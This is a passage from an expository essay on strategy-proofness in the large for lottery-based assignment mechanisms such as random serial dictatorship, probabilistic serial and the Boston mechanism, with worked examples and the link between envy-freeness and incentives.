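# Strategy-proofness in the large for random assignment: what it guarantees and where it falls short

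## Random assignment and the cost of exact strategy-proofness

Random assignment uses lotteries, without money, to allocate indivisible objects to people who can use one each. Cities assign public school places this way, and universities assign dormitory rooms. A mechanism is the rule that turns participants' reported preferences into lotteries. It is strategy-proof (SP) if no one can ever get something better by lying, whatever the others report. Few mechanisms meet that standard, and those that do are wasteful or unfair in other ways. For markets with many participants, Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, proposed a weaker standard, strategy-proofness in the large (SP-L), which requires the gain from lying to vanish as the market grows.

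### Agents, objects and lotteries

The model goes back to Hylland and Zeckhauser's *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions* (1979). There are n agents and a finite number of object types. Each type, such as a school, has a fixed number of identical copies, such as seats, called its capacity. Every agent receives one copy of one type. If agents outnumber copies, a "null object" with enough capacity for everyone represents receiving nothing. Agents care only about what they themselves receive, and the objects have no preferences over agents, unlike in two-sided matching. Payments are not allowed. Hylland and Zeckhauser took this ban as society's decision and did not argue for it, remarking that few university faculties would let their wealthier members pay to avoid committee work.

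Without money, treating people equally usually requires a lottery. A random assignment is a table with a row for each agent and a column for each object type, where each entry is the agent's probability of getting that type. Every row sums to one, and no column sums to more than the type's capacity. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, every such table can be implemented by a single lottery over complete, feasible assignments that gives each agent exactly the probabilities in the table. Separate lotteries for each agent could instead overfill one school and leave another half empty. Hylland and Zeckhauser described one way to run the single lottery, which randomly shifts probability around cycles in the table until every entry is 0 or 1.

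A ranking of the objects (a first, then b, then c) is ordinal information, and it leaves many choices between lotteries open, such as whether the agent prefers b for certain to a coin toss between a and c. That choice depends on the agent's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which are numbers for each object such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected value. An agent with utilities 100, 80 and 0 for a, b and c takes b, since the coin toss has an expected value of only 50. An agent with utilities 100, 10 and 0 has the same ranking but takes the coin toss. A payoff type describes an agent's preferences over lotteries as well as objects. Most mechanisms in use collect only rankings, largely for practical reasons. In *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025) study the harder case of agents who receive bundles.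 They point out that preferences over lotteries are difficult to elicit and that a designer does well to assume little about behaviour.

We can compare some pairs of lotteries using only the agent's ranking of the objects. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every k, it gives the agent at least as high a chance of getting one of their top k objects. The agent then likes the first lottery at least as much as the second under any utilities consistent with the ranking.

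There are three notions of efficiency for random assignments. A random assignment is ex post efficient if, whatever the lottery's outcome, no reallocation of the objects would help one agent without hurting another. It is ordinally efficient (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2001, *A new solution to the random assignment problem*) if no other random assignment stochastically dominates it for all agents. It is ex ante efficient if no other random assignment raises one agent's expected utility without lowering someone else's. Ex ante efficiency implies ordinal efficiency, which implies ex post efficiency, but the converses fail. Hylland and Zeckhauser gave the example of three agents and three objects, with utilities 100, 10, 0 for two of the agents and 100, 80, 0 for the third. If the agents choose in random order, each has a one-third chance of each object, and their expected utilities are 36⅔, 36⅔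 and 60. Giving the third agent the middle object and letting the other two toss a coin for the best one raises these to 50, 50 and 80. A designer who sees only rankings cannot find this improvement, because all three agents rank the objects identically.

Fairness conditions also range from strong to weak. A mechanism is envy-free if no agent prefers another agent's lottery to their own. The ordinal version requires each agent's lottery to stochastically dominate everyone else's, while the cardinal version compares expected utilities and is easier to satisfy. Symmetry, or equal treatment of equals, is weaker still and requires only that two agents with the same preferences get equally good lotteries.

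Exact strategy-proofness can now take its formal shape. Write t for an agent's true payoff type, t′ for any false report, s for the list of everyone else's reports, and L(t, s) for the lottery that the agent receives. The mechanism is SP if, for every market size and every t, t′ and s,

expected utility of L(t, s) ≥ expected utility of L(t′, s),

with both sides computed from the true utilities. For a mechanism that collects rankings, the inequality has to hold for every utility function consistent with the true ranking. That is equivalent, as Mennle and Seuken (2014), in *Partial Strategyproofness*, note, to a demand that the truthful lottery stochastically dominate every lottery the agent could get by lying. The attraction is easy to see. Parents need not guess how popular each school will be, and, as Azevedo and Budish stress, those without the information or the cunning to game the system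 lose nothing to those who have it. The reports also tell the school district which schools people really want.

### Four mechanisms

Random serial dictatorship (RSD), also called random priority, draws an order of the agents uniformly at random. Each agent in turn takes their favourite object among those with copies left. An agent's report has no effect on what remains when their turn comes, so reporting truthfully is always optimal and RSD is strategy-proof. It is also ex post efficient. It is not envy-free, because for some utilities an agent prefers another agent's lottery to their own before the order is drawn.

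Bogomolnaia and Moulin's probabilistic serial mechanism (PS) treats each copy of an object as one unit of divisible probability. From time 0 to time 1, each agent "eats" at speed one from their favourite object type that has not yet run out. The amount of each type an agent has eaten by time 1 is their probability of getting it. With truthful reports, the result is ordinally efficient and envy-free. The original algorithm needs strict rankings, but *A solution to the random assignment problem over the complete domain* (Katta and Sethuraman, 2004) extends it to allow ties. PS is not SP, because an agent who values two objects almost equally can sometimes gain by swapping them in their report.

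In the Hylland–Zeckhauser pseudomarket (HZ), agents report utilities. Each agent gets the same budget of artificial money, and each object type has a price per unit of probability, with at least one price at zero. The mechanism buys each agent the best lottery the budget allows, or the cheapest of these if several are equally good. Prices are set so that total demand for each type equals its capacity, and Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that such prices always exist. In their worked example, 21 people compete for positions A, B and C, with seven places each, and with budgets of 1 the market clears at prices of 10/7, 8/7 and 0. Two of the people both rank A first, B second and C third, but one values B at 86 out of 100 and gets a 7/8 chance of B, while the other values B at 71 and gets a 7/10 chance of A. The outcome is ex ante efficient for the reported utilities, and nobody envies anyone because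 all agents choose from the same set of affordable lotteries.

Under the Boston mechanism, seats at each school go first to the students who rank it first, with ties broken by lottery. Any remaining seats go to those who rank the school second, then third, and so on. Harvard College adopted essentially this rule in 1977 to assign freshmen to houses, after administrators noticed how few students were getting their first choice. Hylland and Zeckhauser immediately saw the flaw. A student who expects high demand for their favourite house can list a less popular second choice first, giving up a small chance of the favourite for a much better chance of the second choice. Harvard's administrators believed that many students did this. Variants of the mechanism have nonetheless spread widely, and Mennle and Seuken list Minneapolis, Seattle and San Diego among the places that use them to assign school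 seats.

### What random serial dictatorship wastes

Of these four, only RSD is SP, and an example from Bogomolnaia and Moulin shows what it gives up. There are four agents and one copy each of the objects a, b, c and d. Agents 1 and 2 rank the objects a, b, c, d, while agents 3 and 4 rank them b, a, d, c.

Under RSD, agent 1 comes first in the order with probability 1/4 and takes a. Agent 1 comes second with probability 1/4. In that case, agent 2 went first with probability 1/3 and took a, so agent 1 takes b; otherwise agent 3 or 4 went first and took b, so agent 1 takes a. Agent 1 therefore gets a with probability 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12 and b with probability 1/12. The same reasoning about the third and fourth places gives 5/12 for c and 1/12 for d. Under PS, agents 1 and 2 eat a while agents 3 and 4 eat b, and both objects run out at time 1/2. Agents 1 and 2 then eat c while agents 3 and 4 eat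 d, until both run out at time 1.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSD, agents 1 and 2 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| RSD, agents 3 and 4 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| PS, agents 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| PS, agents 3 and 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

For agents 1 and 2, PS raises the chance of the best object from 5/12 to 1/2, leaves the chance of a top-two object at 1/2, and raises the chance of a top-three object from 11/12 to 1. The other pair gains in the same way. So the PS lottery stochastically dominates the RSD lottery for all four agents, and each strictly prefers it whatever their utilities. Che and Kojima (2010) discuss a version with the null object in place of c and d in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Probabilistic Serial and Random Priority Mechanisms*. They trace the inefficiency to the orders in which two agents with the same ranking come first and second, because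 the second then takes an object that an agent of the other kind wanted more. Once the order is known, no trade is possible, because the holder of b would give it up only for a, and the holder of a wants to keep it. Before the draw, agents 1 and 3 would both gain if agent 1 gave agent 3 a 1/12 chance of b in return for a 1/12 chance of a.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. Che and Kojima cite a comparison by Parag Pathak on data for about 8,000 students in New York City, in which many students got a better lottery under PS than under RSD, but the difference was small. The loss in Hylland and Zeckhauser's three-agent example persists even in large markets. If that market is copied a thousand times, RSD still gives every agent a one-third chance of each type of object, because all the rankings agree, and PS does no better. Only a mechanism that uses information about how strongly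 agents prefer one object to another can recover that loss.

### Two impossibility theorems

Hylland and Zeckhauser left open whether a mechanism that collects utilities could keep RSD's incentives without its waste. David Gale turned this into a conjecture in 1987, and Lin Zhou proved a stronger form of it in 1990. Anno (2024), in *Note on Gale's conjecture in one-sided matching problems*, states the conditions precisely. Suppose there are n agents and n objects, with n at least three, each agent must receive exactly one object, and agents may report any utilities. Then no mechanism is SP, ex ante efficient and symmetric, even if symmetry requires only that agents with identical utilities get the same expected utility.

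A three-agent version of Anno's proof shows the conflict. Suppose a mechanism has all three properties and every agent values only object a. By symmetry, each gets a with probability 1/3. Now suppose that agents 1 and 2 also put some value on b, and agent 3 on c, but all three still like a best. Anno shows that strategy-proofness and efficiency together keep each agent's chance of a at 1/3. Efficiency also requires that whichever of agents 1 and 2 values b more gets it with probability 2/3, and the other with probability 1/3. The agent who values b less can then claim to value it more than the other does, which doubles their chance of b without changing their chance of a, so the mechanism is not strategy-proof. Anno also shows that the conflict remains if we replace symmetry with a different fairness condition, that every agent does at least as well as under a uniform lottery over all the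 objects.

The conflict with strategy-proofness remains under weaker efficiency requirements. Ordinal efficiency is a more natural requirement than ex ante efficiency for a mechanism that uses only rankings. But Bogomolnaia and Moulin showed that with at least four agents and four objects, and strict preferences, no mechanism satisfies ordinal efficiency, strategy-proofness and equal treatment of equals. *Fairness and Efficiency* (2014) proves that no strategy-proof mechanism is both envy-free and ex post efficient, even though ex post efficiency is the weakest of the efficiency conditions.

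A designer who insists on SP and equal treatment is left with something that looks a lot like RSD. For three agents and three acceptable objects, Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that RSD is the only mechanism that is SP, ex post efficient and symmetric. Economists long conjectured that this held more generally, until Aytek Erdil showed in 2014 that it fails when agents have outside options (*An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule*, 2025, recounts this history). So some alternatives to RSD exist, but none that satisfies SP and equal treatment is ordinally efficient in markets with four or more agents.

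A mechanism must therefore give up SP, ex ante efficiency or equal treatment of equals, and the mechanisms above illustrate the choices in Zhou's theorem. Letting agents pick in a fixed order, such as by seniority, is SP and (if nobody is indifferent between objects) ex ante efficient, but it treats equals very unequally. RSD treats equals equally but is not ex ante efficient, while HZ meets both of these conditions but is not SP. The case for relaxing SP rather than the other two is that SP is an extreme requirement. Azevedo and Budish observe that a mechanism fails it if a single participant, in a single configuration of preferences, can gain any amount at all by lying. The theorems show that some profitable lie must exist if the other two conditions hold, but they leave open how large the gains must be and how often a participant could hope to find one.

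### Size and the incentive to lie

Economists had answered that question for ordinary markets well before anyone asked it about school seats. In *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, Postlewaite and Roberts (1976) showed that a consumer can generally gain by misstating demand to move prices, but that the gain goes to zero as consumers multiply, provided that the economy grows by replication or approaches a limit at which small changes in the population cannot make equilibrium prices jump. Peter Hammond (1979) studied an economy with a continuum of agents, each too small to affect anything, and showed that there, as Azevedo and Budish summarise it, envy-freeness implies strategy-proofness. A continuum is an idealisation, and *Implementation in Economies with a Continuum of Agents* (Mas-Colell and Vives, 1993) tested the robustness of such results on large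 finite economies. Hylland and Zeckhauser, also in 1979, applied the idea to lotteries. In one example, three agents have utilities of (100, 90, 0), (100, 60, 0) and (100, 10, 0) for three single positions. The middle agent can overstate the value of the second position as 77.46, which raises its price and lowers the price of the best one. The first agent, who buys only the second position, then gets less of it, and the liar takes up the difference, raising their expected utility from 53.3 to 55.0. With 81 agents, 27 places in each position and values for the second position running from 90 down to 10, the agent who values it at 60 can still move prices, but every lie now makes that agent worse off. Hylland and Zeckhauser argued from such cases that agents would report honestly when they are numerous relative to positions. Much later, *A Pseudo-Market Approach to Allocation with Priorities*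 (He, Miralles and colleagues, 2018) proved that a class of pseudomarkets with HZ as a special case is asymptotically incentive compatible, and described the result as new even for HZ.

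## What strategy-proofness in the large requires

Each early result on large markets covered one family of mechanisms and used its own definition of a vanishing gain from misreporting. Azevedo and Budish wanted a single condition that a designer could check for any mechanism, with or without prices. Such a condition must specify how the market grows and in what sense the gain vanishes, because both can vary.

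### A growing market

Azevedo and Budish's model fixes the list of object types and a finite list of payoff types, each with a utility between 0 and 1 for every object. Only the number of agents and the number of copies grow. For random assignment, Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Supplementary Appendix to "Strategy-proofness in the Large"*, give each object type a fixed share q of the market, so n agents compete for about qn copies of it. The null object makes up any shortfall in copies. A school district growing this way gets more children and seats but no new schools. Azevedo and Budish acknowledge that a finite list of payoff types is an important limitation in two-sided matching, where newcomers are also new partners for others to rank. It matters less in random assignment, since a fixed number of schools allows only finitely many rankings, and utilities can come from a finite scale such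 as whole points out of 100.

A mechanism is now a sequence of rules, one for each market size. Azevedo and Budish assume that every rule is anonymous, meaning that an agent's lottery depends only on the agent's own report and on how many others made each possible report. RSD is anonymous because the order is random, but a rule that has agents pick in order of seniority is not.

As before, L(t, s) is the lottery an agent gets by reporting t when the other n − 1 agents report the list s. An agent who must choose a report before seeing s can only weigh the possibilities. Suppose that the others' reports are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), each a draw from the same distribution m over payoff types. The agent then expects the lottery

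φ^n(t, m) = Σ Pr(s | m) · L(t, s),

where the sum runs over all possible lists s. This is the interim lottery, so called because the agent knows their own preferences at this stage but not the others' reports. The distribution m describes what the others report, which need not be what they want.

An example from the supplementary appendix shows how the interim lottery behaves as n grows. There are two schools, A and B, each with seats for one-sixth of the students, and everyone prefers either school to no seat. Under m, a student ranks A first with probability 2/3 and B first with probability 1/3. The city uses the Boston mechanism. With six students and one seat at each school, a student who ranks B first gets it with probability 0.456, averaging over what the other five might report. With twelve students and two seats at each school, the probability is 0.485. As the market grows, it approaches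 1/2, which is B's share of seats divided by the share of students who rank it first. For a student who ranks A first, the chance of getting A approaches (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. In a large market, both schools almost certainly fill in the first round, so a student who misses their first choice has almost no chance of getting their second.

These limiting chances make up the mechanism's large-market limit, φ^∞(t, m), the lottery that φ^n(t, m) approaches as n goes to infinity. Some mechanisms have no such limit. For example, if a city ran RSD when the number of students was even and the Boston mechanism when it was odd, the lotteries would not converge.

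An older way to enlarge a market is to copy every agent the same number of times. In *Strategyproofness in the Large as a Desideratum for Market Design*, Azevedo and Budish (2011) gave two reasons for using random draws instead. With n agents, replication can represent only distributions whose shares are multiples of 1/n. It can also preserve an exact tie as the market grows. Half a million copies of the pair "heads, tails" contain exactly 500,000 heads, so a single switch decides which side has the majority. By contrast, a million tosses of a fair coin produce exactly 500,000 heads less than once in a thousand attempts.

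### The definition and its quantifiers

A mechanism in which agents report payoff types is strategy-proof in the large if, for every full-support distribution m and every ε > 0, there is a market size n0 such that, for all n ≥ n0 and all payoff types t and t′,

u_t[φ^n(t, m)] ≥ u_t[φ^n(t′, m)] − ε.

Here u_t[·] is the expected utility of an agent whose true type is t, and full support means that m gives every payoff type positive probability. If the mechanism has a limit, the condition is equivalent to

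u_t[φ^∞(t, m)] ≥ u_t[φ^∞(t′, m)] for every full-support m and all t and t′.

A mechanism that fails the condition is manipulable in the large.

The Boston mechanism is not strategy-proof in the large, as the two-school market shows. A student with utility 1 for A and 0.8 for B expects utility 0.25 from ranking truthfully and 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4 from ranking B first. The gain of 0.15 remains in the limit, so no n0 exists for ε = 0.1. Any student who prefers A but values B more than half as much as A gains from the same lie. In their 2011 paper, Azevedo and Budish called such manipulations persistent, in contrast to those that vanish as the market grows.

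The definition lets n0 depend on the distribution m and the tolerance ε. For a given m and ε, the same n0 must work for every true type and every lie.

An artificial rule can be SP-L and still usually run the Boston mechanism in a fairly large market. Fix one payoff type r, and let the mechanism run RSD if at least one agent reports r and the Boston mechanism otherwise. Let p be the probability of r under m. If any other agent reports r, the mechanism runs RSD regardless of what the remaining agent reports, so truth is optimal. An agent can benefit from lying only if none of the n − 1 others reports r, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(n−1), and even then the gain is at most 1. Since this probability goes to zero as n grows, the rule is SP-L. With p = 1/100, the probability is below 1% in a market of 500 agents. With p = 1/10,000, a market of 500 runs the Boston mechanism about 95%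 of the time, and the probability falls below 1% only with nearly 50,000 agents. No single n0 covers all distributions, because p can be arbitrarily small. The full-support condition rules out only p = 0, where the rule would always run the Boston mechanism.

### Between strategy-proofness and equilibrium

SP-L weakens SP in two ways. It allows a small gain from lying and applies only once the market is large, whereas SP requires truth-telling to be exactly optimal in markets of every size. It also limits only the average gain from lying over the lists of reports that m could produce, whereas SP rules out a gain for every list (ex post).

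Because SP-L averages over the other agents' reports, a mechanism can satisfy it even if, in every market size, lying gains a great deal against some list of reports, provided that such lists become improbable or that the gains from some lists cancel against losses from others. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe SP-L as a condition on interim incentives, and contrast it with asymptotic strategy-proofness, which requires the gain to vanish whatever the others actually report. Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova (2026), in *Fairness and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, make the same distinction between incentives in expectation and incentives ex post. Their mechanism gives agents little to gain from lying against actual reports, but unlike SP-L it requires the designer to specify a limiting economy in advance, and the guarantee holds only when the reports are close to that economy.

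Azevedo and Budish base the interim test on the assumption that participants in a large market may have some idea, possibly a wrong one, of how others' reports are distributed, but do not know the reports themselves. For example, a parent may have heard that twice as many families want A as want B without knowing what any particular family wrote on its form.

Approximate Bayes–Nash incentive compatibility also uses the interim view, but it requires truth to be nearly optimal only when the others' reports follow the true distribution of payoff types, which everyone is supposed to know. SP-L requires the same for every full-support m. An agent who is wrong about the others' reports therefore still has almost nothing to gain from lying, whether the agent judges by the mistaken belief or by the correct distribution, as long as both have full support. Truth also remains nearly optimal if the others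 lie systematically, because their lying only changes the distribution of reports from one m to another. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, by contrast, an agent who expects others to depart from their equilibrium strategies may have good reason to depart too.

| Condition | Others' reports | Gain from lying |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy-proof | Any list | None, in any market size |
| Asymptotically strategy-proof | Any list | Below any given ε in a large enough market |
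| Strategy-proof in the large | i.i.d. draws from any full-support distribution | Below any given ε in a large enough market |
| Approximately Bayes–Nash incentive compatible | i.i.d. draws from the true distribution of types | Below any given ε in a large enough market |

Each condition in the table implies the one below it, provided that the true distribution of types has full support.

### Prices that no one agent can move

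Azevedo and Budish interpret SP-L as a generalised form of price-taking. A shopper who buys a loaf of bread treats its price as given, and so has no reason to pretend to dislike bread. An agent facing random reports from others is in a similar position. If each report were a coin toss, one toss would decide whether heads or tails had the majority only when the others split evenly. This happens about 8% of the time with 100 other tosses, and about 0.8% with 10,000. A lemma in *Appendix to "Strategy-Proofness in the Large"* (Azevedo and Budish, 2018) establishes the general version. By switching reports, an agent changes the probabilities of the possible distributions of reports, but for any full-support m the total change shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. If prices depend only on the distribution of reports, the agent's effect on the probability of each price also shrinks towards zero. One report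 may still change a price in some realisations.

Most assignment mechanisms have no explicit prices, but they have statistics that work like prices. In PS, these are the times at which objects run out. In the earlier two-school market, two-thirds of the agents start on A, which has capacity for one-sixth of the market, so it runs out at time (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. By then the other third have eaten half of B. Everyone then eats the remaining half, which takes another 1/12, so B runs out at time 1/3. An agent who ranks A first gets A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 1/12. An agent who ranks B first gets B with probability 1/3. So if the run-out times stay fixed, an agent who prefers A but ranks B first gives up a 1/4 chance of A for an additional 1/4 chance of B.

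Nguyen and colleagues show that the analogy with prices is exact. Suppose the clock runs backwards from 1 to 0, and each object's price is the reading when it runs out. In the example, A costs 3/4, B costs 2/3 and the null object is free. Each agent then draws a random budget, uniform between 0 and 1, and receives the object they rank highest among those they can afford. An agent who prefers A gets it with a budget of at least 3/4, which has probability 1/4, and gets B with a budget between 2/3 and 3/4, which has probability 1/12. These are the same chances as under PS. If prices are fixed, a truthful agent gets their favourite affordable object at every budget, and a lie can only replace it with a worse one.

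RSD has cutoffs in the random order instead. In a large version of the same market, A is still available to roughly the first quarter of students in the order, and B to roughly the first third. The cutoffs vary from one draw to the next, and *Stability and Efficiency of Random Serial Dictatorship* (2021) proves bounds on how far they differ from their large-market values, for given numbers of students and schools. RSD is SP regardless of these bounds, but they help justify treating cutoffs as fixed when studying large school-assignment systems, including in empirical work that uses the lotteries to estimate how good schools are.

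In the Boston mechanism, the price-like statistics are the admission chances, 1/4 for A and 1/2 for B. A student cannot change these either, but may still want to lie. Azevedo and Budish explain the difference using an agent's budget set, which contains every lottery the agent could get by changing their report while the statistics stay fixed. In the example, the Boston budget set includes one lottery with a 1/4 chance of A and another with a 1/2 chance of B. The student with utilities 1 and 0.8 prefers the second, but a truthful report gives the first. Under PS, a truthful report always gives the best lottery in the budget set. When such statistics determine everyone's lottery, a mechanism is manipulable in the large if an agent who cannot influence them still wants to lie.

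The Wharton School relied on this reasoning when it adopted an SP-L mechanism to allocate courses. Azevedo and Budish quote the school's training manual, which told students to take the clearing prices as given and report their true preferences, because "you are only one of 1600 students".

### What one agent can count on

To find a profitable lie, a family has to learn how the mechanism works, how popular each school is, and perhaps how other families will try to game it. Let c be the utility the family loses from this effort, or from a dislike of lying. If the mechanism is SP-L, then for any full-support m and any c > 0, the best lie gains less than c once the market is large enough, so the family does better by reporting truthfully.

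The same inequality protects people who never think about strategy. Azevedo and Budish give the examples of some parents in school choice and small investors in government bond auctions. In a large enough market, such a person's expected utility is within c of what the best possible report would give. Under the Boston mechanism, by contrast, a naive student with utilities 1 and 0.8 in the two-school market loses 0.15 even in the limit.

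Both guarantees compare an agent's possible reports while holding the distribution of the others' reports fixed. If many other families change their reports, the run-out times or cutoffs will shift, and the definition doesn't prevent a truthful family from getting a worse lottery than before, although reporting truthfully is still close to its best option. The guarantees also limit only the expected gain from lying, so a family that could see all the other reports might sometimes gain much more than c by lying.

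The definition may also seem to require too much knowledge, since each m is a precise distribution and a parent may not know whether a new school will be popular. Suppose the parent thinks that either two-thirds or one-third of the other families rank A first, with equal probability. From the parent's point of view, the others' reports are then no longer independent, because each family seen to choose A makes it more likely that the next one will too. Economists call this aggregate uncertainty.

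The definition of SP-L also covers an agent who is unsure which distribution the others' reports come from. Suppose the agent believes that, with probability p_k, these reports are i.i.d. draws from a full-support distribution m_k, for k = 1, …, K. For a given ε, each m_k has a threshold n_k, and in markets larger than n_k the agent gains at most ε by lying if m_k is the right distribution. In a market larger than all of these thresholds, the agent gains at most ε whichever distribution is right. The expected gain from lying is the average of these gains, weighted by the p_k, so it is also at most ε. Truthful reporting is therefore nearly optimal even if the agent doesn't know which distribution is right.

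Azevedo and Budish make this argument for finitely many distributions, which guarantees that a largest threshold exists. A belief spread over infinitely many full-support distributions may have no largest threshold, as the artificial rule with the rare type r shows. Even then, truth is nearly optimal in a large enough market, because a fixed belief puts little probability on distributions whose thresholds exceed some very large number, and the lie gains at most 1 even if one of those distributions is correct. The market size required depends on the belief and can be very large for someone who thinks that certain payoff types are probably extremely rare.

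### Voting and the strict version

SP-L is useless for judging voting rules, because every anonymous voting rule satisfies it. Azevedo and Budish prove that every anonymous envy-free mechanism is SP-L, and voting rules are envy-free because everyone gets the same outcome in an election.

Consider a town that chooses between a park and a road, and builds the park if the number of votes for it is even. A voter who knew how the others had voted could always get their preferred outcome, but would often have to vote against their true preference to do so. The rule therefore fails asymptotic strategy-proofness badly. Now suppose there are ten other voters, each of whom votes for the park with probability 0.6. The chance that an even number of them vote for the park differs from one-half by less than one in ten million. Whichever way the remaining voter votes, the chance that the park is built is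 almost exactly one-half, so neither lying nor voting truthfully gives that voter any practical advantage.

Assignment is different because an agent who has no influence on run-out times still has a large influence on which object they personally get. To separate the two cases, Azevedo and Budish define a mechanism as strictly SP-L if it is SP-L and if, for every payoff type t, there are some other report t′ and some full-support m such that

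u_t[φ^∞(t, m)] > u_t[φ^∞(t′, m)].

If the mechanism has no limit, the advantage of truth over t′ must stay above some positive number as n grows. PS satisfies this extra requirement in the two-school market, where an agent who prefers A is strictly worse off ranking B first. The voting rules fail it, as does a lottery that assigns seats regardless of the reports, even though that lottery is exactly SP.

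The requirement is often easy to check. Azevedo and Budish say that "my play matters" in a mechanism if, for every payoff type, some false report gives a different expected utility from the truth in the limit, for at least one m. In an SP-L mechanism, the truth must then give the higher expected utility, so an SP-L mechanism in which my play matters is strictly SP-L. They also consider a stronger version, in which truth must strictly beat every false report for some m. A mechanism that uses only rankings cannot satisfy it if two payoff types have the same ranking but different utilities, because reporting either type always leads to the same lottery.

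All anonymous voting rules pass SP-L, so comparing them requires another criterion. Azevedo and Budish point to work by Gabriel Carroll, who takes a similar interim view of voting but studies how quickly the incentive to lie disappears as the electorate grows.

### Priority groups

In school choice, cities often give priority to children who live near a school or have a sibling there, which anonymity rules out. Azevedo and Budish therefore extend the definition to semi-anonymous mechanisms, an idea they take from Ehud Kalai's work on large games. Each agent belongs to one of a finite number of groups, and an agent's lottery depends on their own report, their group and the distribution of reports within each group. A payoff type includes both group and preferences, and m is a distribution over these combined types, so families near a popular school can have different preferences, on average,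 from families across town.

The only change Azevedo and Budish make to the condition itself is that the inequality now compares a true type t with false reports t′ from the same group. They assume that agents can misstate their preferences but not their group. In a school lottery with sibling and neighbourhood priority, SP-L therefore limits what a family can gain by changing its ranking of schools, but not what it can gain by giving a false address.

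## Why envy-free mechanisms satisfy the condition

To check SP-L from the definition, a designer would need the interim lottery for every report and every full-support distribution, in ever larger markets. Azevedo and Budish found a much simpler sufficient condition. A mechanism is SP-L if agents never envy each other's lotteries, or if any envy comes only from bad luck in a tie-breaking draw.

### The theorem

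The result concerns anonymous mechanisms and uses the cardinal version of envy-freeness (EF). EF must hold for every market size and every list of reports, with envy judged by the agents' reported payoff types.

RSD is not envy-free, so Azevedo and Budish also define a weaker condition, envy-free but for tie-breaking (EF-TB). Each agent draws a lottery number between 0 and 1, and the assignment can depend on both the reports and the numbers. After the draw, no agent prefers the outcome of anyone with a worse number. RSD meets this condition because an agent who picks earlier could have taken whatever a later agent took. Every EF mechanism also meets it, since the assignment need not depend on the numbers.

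Theorem 1 of *Strategy-proofness in the Large* is that every EF-TB mechanism, and therefore every EF mechanism, is SP-L. The theorem also limits the gain from lying at each market size. For each full-support m and each ε > 0, there is a constant C such that, for all n, t and t′, an agent of type t who reports t′ gains at most

C·n^(−1/2+ε) if the mechanism is EF, and C·n^(−1/4+ε) if it is EF-TB.

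Here ε is a small correction to the exponent, unrelated to the tolerance ε in the definition of SP-L. C may depend on m and ε, but not on n or the types.

Hammond linked envy to incentives for a continuum of agents in 1979, before SP-L was introduced. Echenique and colleagues also credit Matthew Jackson and Ilan Kremer, who found that the absence of envy in the limit is necessary for robust approximate implementation and, under further assumptions, sufficient. It is also necessary for SP-L. If a mechanism has a large-market limit, agents who report t′ receive φ^∞(t′, m), so the SP-L inequality already means that type t does not envy type t′ in the limit. In the two-school market, the 0.15 that a student can gain by lying under the Boston mechanism is also the amount by which a truthful student envies those who rank B first. It is harder to show that the absence of envy in finite markets implies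 SP-L, but this is the direction a designer can use.

### Envy and influence

An agent who lies about their type receives the lottery meant for another type. The lie also changes the set of reports, which may change that lottery.

A small market under PS, with four agents and one copy each of a and b, shows the two effects separately. Agent 1 values a at 1 and b at 0.9. Agent 2 wants only a, agent 3 prefers b to a, and agent 4 wants only b. If everyone is truthful, two agents eat each object, both objects run out at time 1/2, and agent 1 gets a with probability 1/2, for an expected utility of 0.5. If agent 1 claims to prefer b, three agents eat b, which runs out at time 1/3. Agents 1 and 3 then join agent 2 in eating a, of which 2/3 remains, and each of the three gets another 2/9. Agent 1 gets b with probability 1/3 and a with probability 2/9, for an expected utility of 0.522, a gain of 0.022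 over telling the truth.

Agent 3 truthfully ranks b first and gets b with probability 1/2 when everyone reports truthfully. Agent 1 values that lottery at 0.45, which is 0.05 less than its own lottery, so agent 1 does not envy agent 3. Agent 1's whole gain from lying therefore comes from influence. When agent 1 ranks b first instead of a, more of a is left for later, and the lottery for those who rank b first rises in value to agent 1 from 0.45 to 0.522. The table shows what happens if the market contains several copies of each agent and object, and one agent of the first kind lies.

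| Agents | Envy | Influence | Gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.050 | 0.072 | 0.022 |
| 8 | −0.050 | 0.043 | −0.007 |
| 40 | −0.050 | 0.010 | −0.040 |
| 400 | −0.050 | 0.001 | −0.049 |

The envy term stays the same as the market grows, while the influence term shrinks towards zero. With eight agents, the agent who lies already loses more than it gains.

Azevedo and Budish make the same split for any anonymous mechanism, averaging over what the others might report. Let d be the distribution of all n reports, including the agent's own. By anonymity, an agent's lottery depends only on the agent's report and d, so write it as L(t | d). Let Pr(d | t) be the probability of d when the agent reports t and the others' reports are i.i.d. draws from m. The gain from reporting t′ instead of t is then

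Σ Pr(d | t) · (u_t[L(t′ | d)] − u_t[L(t | d)]) + Σ (Pr(d | t′) − Pr(d | t)) · u_t[L(t′ | d)],

where both sums run over all possible d. In the first sum, the distribution of reports stays fixed and the agent merely swaps lotteries, so this sum is type t's average envy of type t′. The second sum is influence, the value of making some distributions more likely and others less likely.

In an EF mechanism, no term of the first sum can be positive if at least one agent reports t′ in d. If nobody does, there is no t′ lottery to envy, and Azevedo and Budish use an arbitrary lottery instead. This affects the bound very little, so any substantial gain from misreporting must come from influence. The probability that none of the other agents reports t′ is (1 − m(t′))^(n−1). If one agent in ten reports t′ on average, this probability is below 0.003% with 100 other agents.

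### How far one report shifts the distribution

Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so the influence term is at most the sum over all d of |Pr(d | t′) − Pr(d | t)|. This sum is the total change in probabilities discussed earlier in connection with price-taking, and Lemma A.1 in Azevedo and Budish's proof shows that it is at most a constant times n^(−1/2+ε) for any full-support m.

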